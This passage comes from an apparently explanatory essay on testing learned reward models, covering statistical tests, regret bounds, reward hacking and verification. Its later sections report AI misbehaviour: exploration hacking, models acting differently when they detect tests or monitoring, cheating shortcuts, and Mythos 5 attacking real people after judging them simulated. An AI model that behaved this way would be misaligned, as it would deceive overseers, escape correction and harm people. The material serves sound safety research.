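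$$1-0.99^{256}\approx 92\%$$

of the time. A reward model can therefore pass the test on 300 random responses and still choose a bad response to almost every prompt.

Keeping bad selections below 1% with $n=256$ would require a failure rate below 0.004% among random responses. To establish that by random sampling, the judges would have to check about 76,000 responses and find no failures. Testing the selection itself requires them to check far fewer. The tester generates 300 groups of 256 responses, uses the reward model to select one from each group, and has the judges check only those 300. If none is bad, the rate of bad selections is below about 1%, with the same 95% confidence. This result applies only to the prompts, language model and value of $n$ used in the test.

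These formulas don't apply to a search for failures that finds none, because the examples it tries are not a random sample. How reassuring the result is depends on how good the search is, and the best way to test the search is to hide known faults and see whether it finds them. Marks and colleagues did this by hiding an objective in a language model. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a similar game with deliberately flawed reward models.

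### Low error and high regret

A low average error doesn't rule out high regret. In the house with the door open, suppose 1% of the test data shows the route through the display room and the rest is split equally among the other three routes. The learned reward is wrong by 8 on the display room and correct elsewhere, so its average error is only 0.08, but the regret is 6.

To see how the two are related, let $\varepsilon$ be the average error and $d_{\min}$ the smallest weight that any behaviour has in the data. The agent chooses the wrong behaviour only if the learned reward overrates it or underrates the best one. The regret can't exceed the sum of those two errors, so

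$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{d_{\min}}.$$

In the house this limit is 0.08/0.01 = 8. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be below 0.01. If the display room made up only a millionth of the data, the average error would have to be below a millionth. Nobody can measure a neural network's error that precisely.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, and similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

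Limiting the optimisation still helps, because it limits how much more common a rare behaviour can become. Let $C$ be a limit on that increase, $\kappa$ the share of the new policy's behaviour that exceeds it, and $B$ the largest possible error. Then

$$\text{error under the new policy}\le C\cdot\text{error on the data}+B\kappa.$$

Best-of-$n$ selection can make a response at most $n$ times as common, so $C=n$ and $\kappa=0$. An average error of 0.01 on random responses can therefore grow to at most 0.16 with $n=16$ and at most 2.56 with $n=256$. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound with the same two parts for policies trained on recorded behaviour. This bound has $\sqrt C$ in place of $C$ because it uses the root-mean-square error on the data.

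A learned reward would be safe under any amount of optimisation if raising it could never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a reward *unhackable* and show that the condition is very strict. Suppose the door is locked and the learned reward gives 6 to the corridor, 5 to the long way round and 0 to standing still. The true returns are 6, 4 and 0, so the learned reward ranks the three behaviours correctly. A robot that uses the corridor on three trips out of four and stands still on the fourth averages 4.5 under both rewards. If it switches to the long way round on every trip, its average learned return rises to 5 and its average true return falls to 4.

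If an agent can mix behaviours freely, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. The error in this example is fairly harmless, since the corridor is still optimal under the learned reward. But a tester can't expect to prove that a learned reward is unhackable and has to ask how much damage a particular amount of optimisation could do.

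All these calculations assume that the tester has measured the error against the right reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still infer the wrong reward, because its model of how people act on their preferences is wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out when a wrong model is harmless. For two of the most common models, the learned reward is sure to be close to the true one only if the person acts as the model predicts for some reward close to their own. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. More demonstrations from the same person would not reveal such an error.

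### What coverage can guarantee

A quality-diversity search gives the share of cells that the tester has checked and repaired. Shihab and Afrin prove three results about how much trust this share justifies. They define a cell's severity as the largest gain in score, from 0 to 1, that any exploit in the cell can achieve.

Suppose a developer has repaired a share $\rho$ of the cells, so that none of them has a severity above $\varepsilon$, and the worst of the other cells has severity $U$. Then at most a share $1-\rho$ of all cells can exceed $\varepsilon$, and

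$$\text{average severity}\le\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U.$$

$U$ has to include any damage from the repair itself, since retraining a network to fix one cell can make another worse.

Coverage alone does not limit the severity of the worst cell. Shihab and Afrin prove this with a grid in which every cell has the same high severity. If a developer perfectly repairs all but one cell, the remaining cell is as severe as before, however large the grid is.

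One illustration used an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, most of them low. After each stage of a search of the grid, a program set the severity of every cell the search had found to 0.017.

| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

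At 96% coverage, the average severity was at most about 0.04, but the worst was 0.62. The average is a fair guide if ordinary users encounter cells more or less at random. The worst case matters more for an optimiser, because it searches for the highest score and so is more likely to end up in the worst cell.

A limit on the worst case requires knowing how quickly severity can change between similar exploits. Suppose severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every possible exploit is within a distance $r$ of one that the tester has checked, and no checked exploit has a severity above $\varepsilon$. Then

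$$\text{worst severity}\le\varepsilon+L\,r.$$

Here $L$ is a *smoothness constant* and $r$ is the *covering radius*. Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their 25 cells for the Qwen reward model. They counted different types of edit as at least 1 apart, estimated $L$ at 0.46 and assumed a repair that left $\varepsilon$ at 0.02. Checking the worst 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells gave a limit of 0.48 each time, because at least one type of edit was still unchecked. The limit fell to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were checked.

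They don't treat even the lower figure as a guarantee, because their $L$ is only the largest rate of change they observed, and two edits in the same cell can be very different. The sudden jump in score near the end of one gibberish attack also suggests that small changes can have large effects. This kind of worst-case limit therefore can't yet be established for a language reward model. It is more realistic for a robot with a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, if an engineer can justify a value for $L$.

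### A driving test for rewards

Under stronger assumptions, a very short test can be conclusive. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares the idea to a driving test, in which a few questions are enough to determine whether a robot's values match a person's. The paper calls a robot $\epsilon$-value aligned if it loses at most $\epsilon$ of true reward from any starting state. With $\epsilon=0$, every policy optimal under the robot's reward must also be optimal under the person's.

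They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features and that the robot acts optimally under its own reward. The tester then only has to check that the robot's weights favour the person's best choice over each alternative. Suppose the robot in the house values the goal at $g$, each step at $s$ and each broken vase at $v$. For the corridor to come out on top, three conditions have to hold:

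| The corridor must beat | Condition |
|---|---|
| Long way round | $-2s>0$ |
| Display room | $2s-v>0$ |
| Standing still | $g+4s>0$ |

The learned reward has $g=10$, $s=-1$ and $v=0$. It passes the tests on the long way round and on standing still, but fails the one on the display room, where $2s-v=-2$. The tester can check the same conditions without knowing the weights by having the robot rank two routes.

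When the door is locked, the test doesn't cover the display room, and the faulty reward passes. A reward with a vase penalty of only 3 would pass even with the door open, because the shortcut saves just two steps. In another house, where the shortcut saves four steps, a robot with that reward would break the vase. A pass therefore applies only to the environment the tester used to work out the questions.

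Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and true reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole optimal policy in it, so this is more a proof of possibility than a practical method.

The tests can be short. In a gridworld with an island, two questions about pairs of routes were enough. In a driving simulator with simulated human answers, a test of six questions, selected from 100 comparisons, classified every reward correctly. But a pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was right only 72% of the time. The theory also requires the tester to ask about preferences or rewards. If the tester can only watch what a robot does in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently next time.

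Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that robots can ask for input about features they lack. This defence is reasonable for a robot with a small task but much weaker for a language reward model. There, the problem is often a feature nobody thought of, such as triple spaces, so a test built from the tester's own list of features doesn't cover it.

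### What a failure shows

One confirmed failure proves that the learned reward is wrong somewhere, but the reward may still be useful. The tester then has to find out how much harm the error does, whether the planned optimiser is likely to reach it, and whether a repair works.

A count of failures is a poor measure of harm, since many of the exploits that Shihab and Afrin counted hardly raised the score. Even so, every exploit of the Qwen model also worked on the RLHFlow model, and 93% of the RLHFlow model's exploits worked on the Qwen model, so switching to another reward model or averaging the two may not solve the problem. For the final decision, the loss of true reward matters more than the gain in learned reward.

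Whether an optimiser reaches a failure depends on how likely it was at the start and on the method. Suppose a kind of bad response has a probability $p$ of one in a million. Best-of-60,000 selection, which has a KL divergence of about 10, would return such a response at most 6% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the KL divergence only guarantees that the new probability $q$ satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\mathrm{KL}.$$

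With the same divergence of 10, $q$ could be as high as 76%, because training can concentrate the whole change on this one kind of response. But training would first have to find such a response, which may never happen if smaller steps toward it don't raise the score. An exploit that works in small steps is therefore more urgent than an equally rare one that works all at once. For example, each checking step added to a solution can raise the average a little more.

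Scoring the old failures again after a repair shows only that the reward model has learned those examples. The tester needs to run a new search on enough new cases. If Shihab and Afrin's 54 held-out problems were a random sample, finding no exploits after the repair would still be consistent with the search succeeding on up to 5% of all problems. The best runs still had two exploits, which raises that limit to about 11%. If the developer makes another repair in response to these results, the next test needs new problems again.

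### A sound reward does not guarantee a sound agent

The CoinRun agents were trained on a correct reward and still learned to run past the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training allows this even when it gets very close to the best possible average reward. Suppose the coin is away from the end of the level in one training level out of 1,000, and missing it reduces the reward by 10. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.01 on average, so training may well stop there. Training to minimise the largest regret over all levels would rule out this agent, because its regret on the rare level is 10. The paper proves that any policy close to optimal by that standard avoids the error.

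AISI's agenda describes a more deliberate failure called *exploration hacking*, in which an agent holds back its best answers during training to avoid being changed by it. Such an agent could do harm even if every policy that is optimal under the reward is safe, because it never becomes one of those policies. A reward can also fail to rule out harmful choices. If many programs solve a task equally well, a misaligned agent could consistently pick those that make a later attack easier, without losing any reward.

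Agents increasingly recognise tests, which limits how much can be learned by testing the finished agent as well. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes act differently when they are monitored.

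A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invites cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

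A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

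Testing the reward directly avoids most of this difficulty. A frozen reward model takes no actions; it only scores a recording or text. It gives a text the same score in a test as in training, provided the input is exactly the same. The tester also doesn't have to wait for an agent to misbehave, because they can write a bad response or construct a bad trajectory and have the model score it.

Test cases that look artificial may get different scores from natural ones with the same content, so some test cases should come from real use. A reward model that reasons in words before giving a score is itself a language model and might react to signs of a test. Testing the reward function can't detect an agent that has learned the wrong goal or is holding back, so the agent needs its own tests, preferably in situations it can't easily distinguish from real use.

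### Matching the evidence to the use

How much evidence a learned reward needs depends on how hard somebody will optimise it.

| Use | Evidence that supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking behaviour from a known source | Few serious errors in a random sample from that source | The source changes |
| Limited optimisation | Few bad winners at the planned strength, and repairs that survive a fresh search | Someone optimises harder or changes the task |
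| Unrestricted training | A limit on the error for everything the agent could do | An assumption behind the limit is false |

For ranking, such as sorting a language model's answers for a person to read, the test on 300 random responses is a sensible minimum. But if strangers can choose what the reward model scores, they can optimise against it themselves, so the test has to be as strict as it is for limited optimisation.

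Limited optimisation includes best-of-$n$ selection with a fixed $n$ and training that stops at a fixed KL divergence. The tester should check behaviour produced by the same method at the same strength, or slightly higher to leave a margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends monitoring four things during training: the KL divergence, accuracy on held-out preferences, the calibration of the reward model and examples with extreme rewards. The extreme examples are probably the most useful for finding loopholes, since an exploit would appear there.

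Developers can train a policy further if they keep correcting the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now produces. This clearly improved results on summaries and chatbot answers, even when the reward model was retrained only after every few updates. But reweighting can't supply information about behaviour that is missing from the old comparisons. People have to label new examples of that behaviour, and developers need to test each corrected reward model before the next stage of training.

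No test described so far justifies unrestricted training on a neural reward model in an open-ended environment. A sample with no errors is evidence only about the distribution it came from, a search can miss failures, and the worst-case theorems need constants that nobody knows for such a model. Unrestricted training can be justified when the environment is small enough to check completely. In the house, a tester can compare the learned and true returns of all four routes, correct the vase term and then let the robot optimise without restriction. If somebody unlocks another door, this check is no longer enough, because the robot could take routes the tester hasn't compared.
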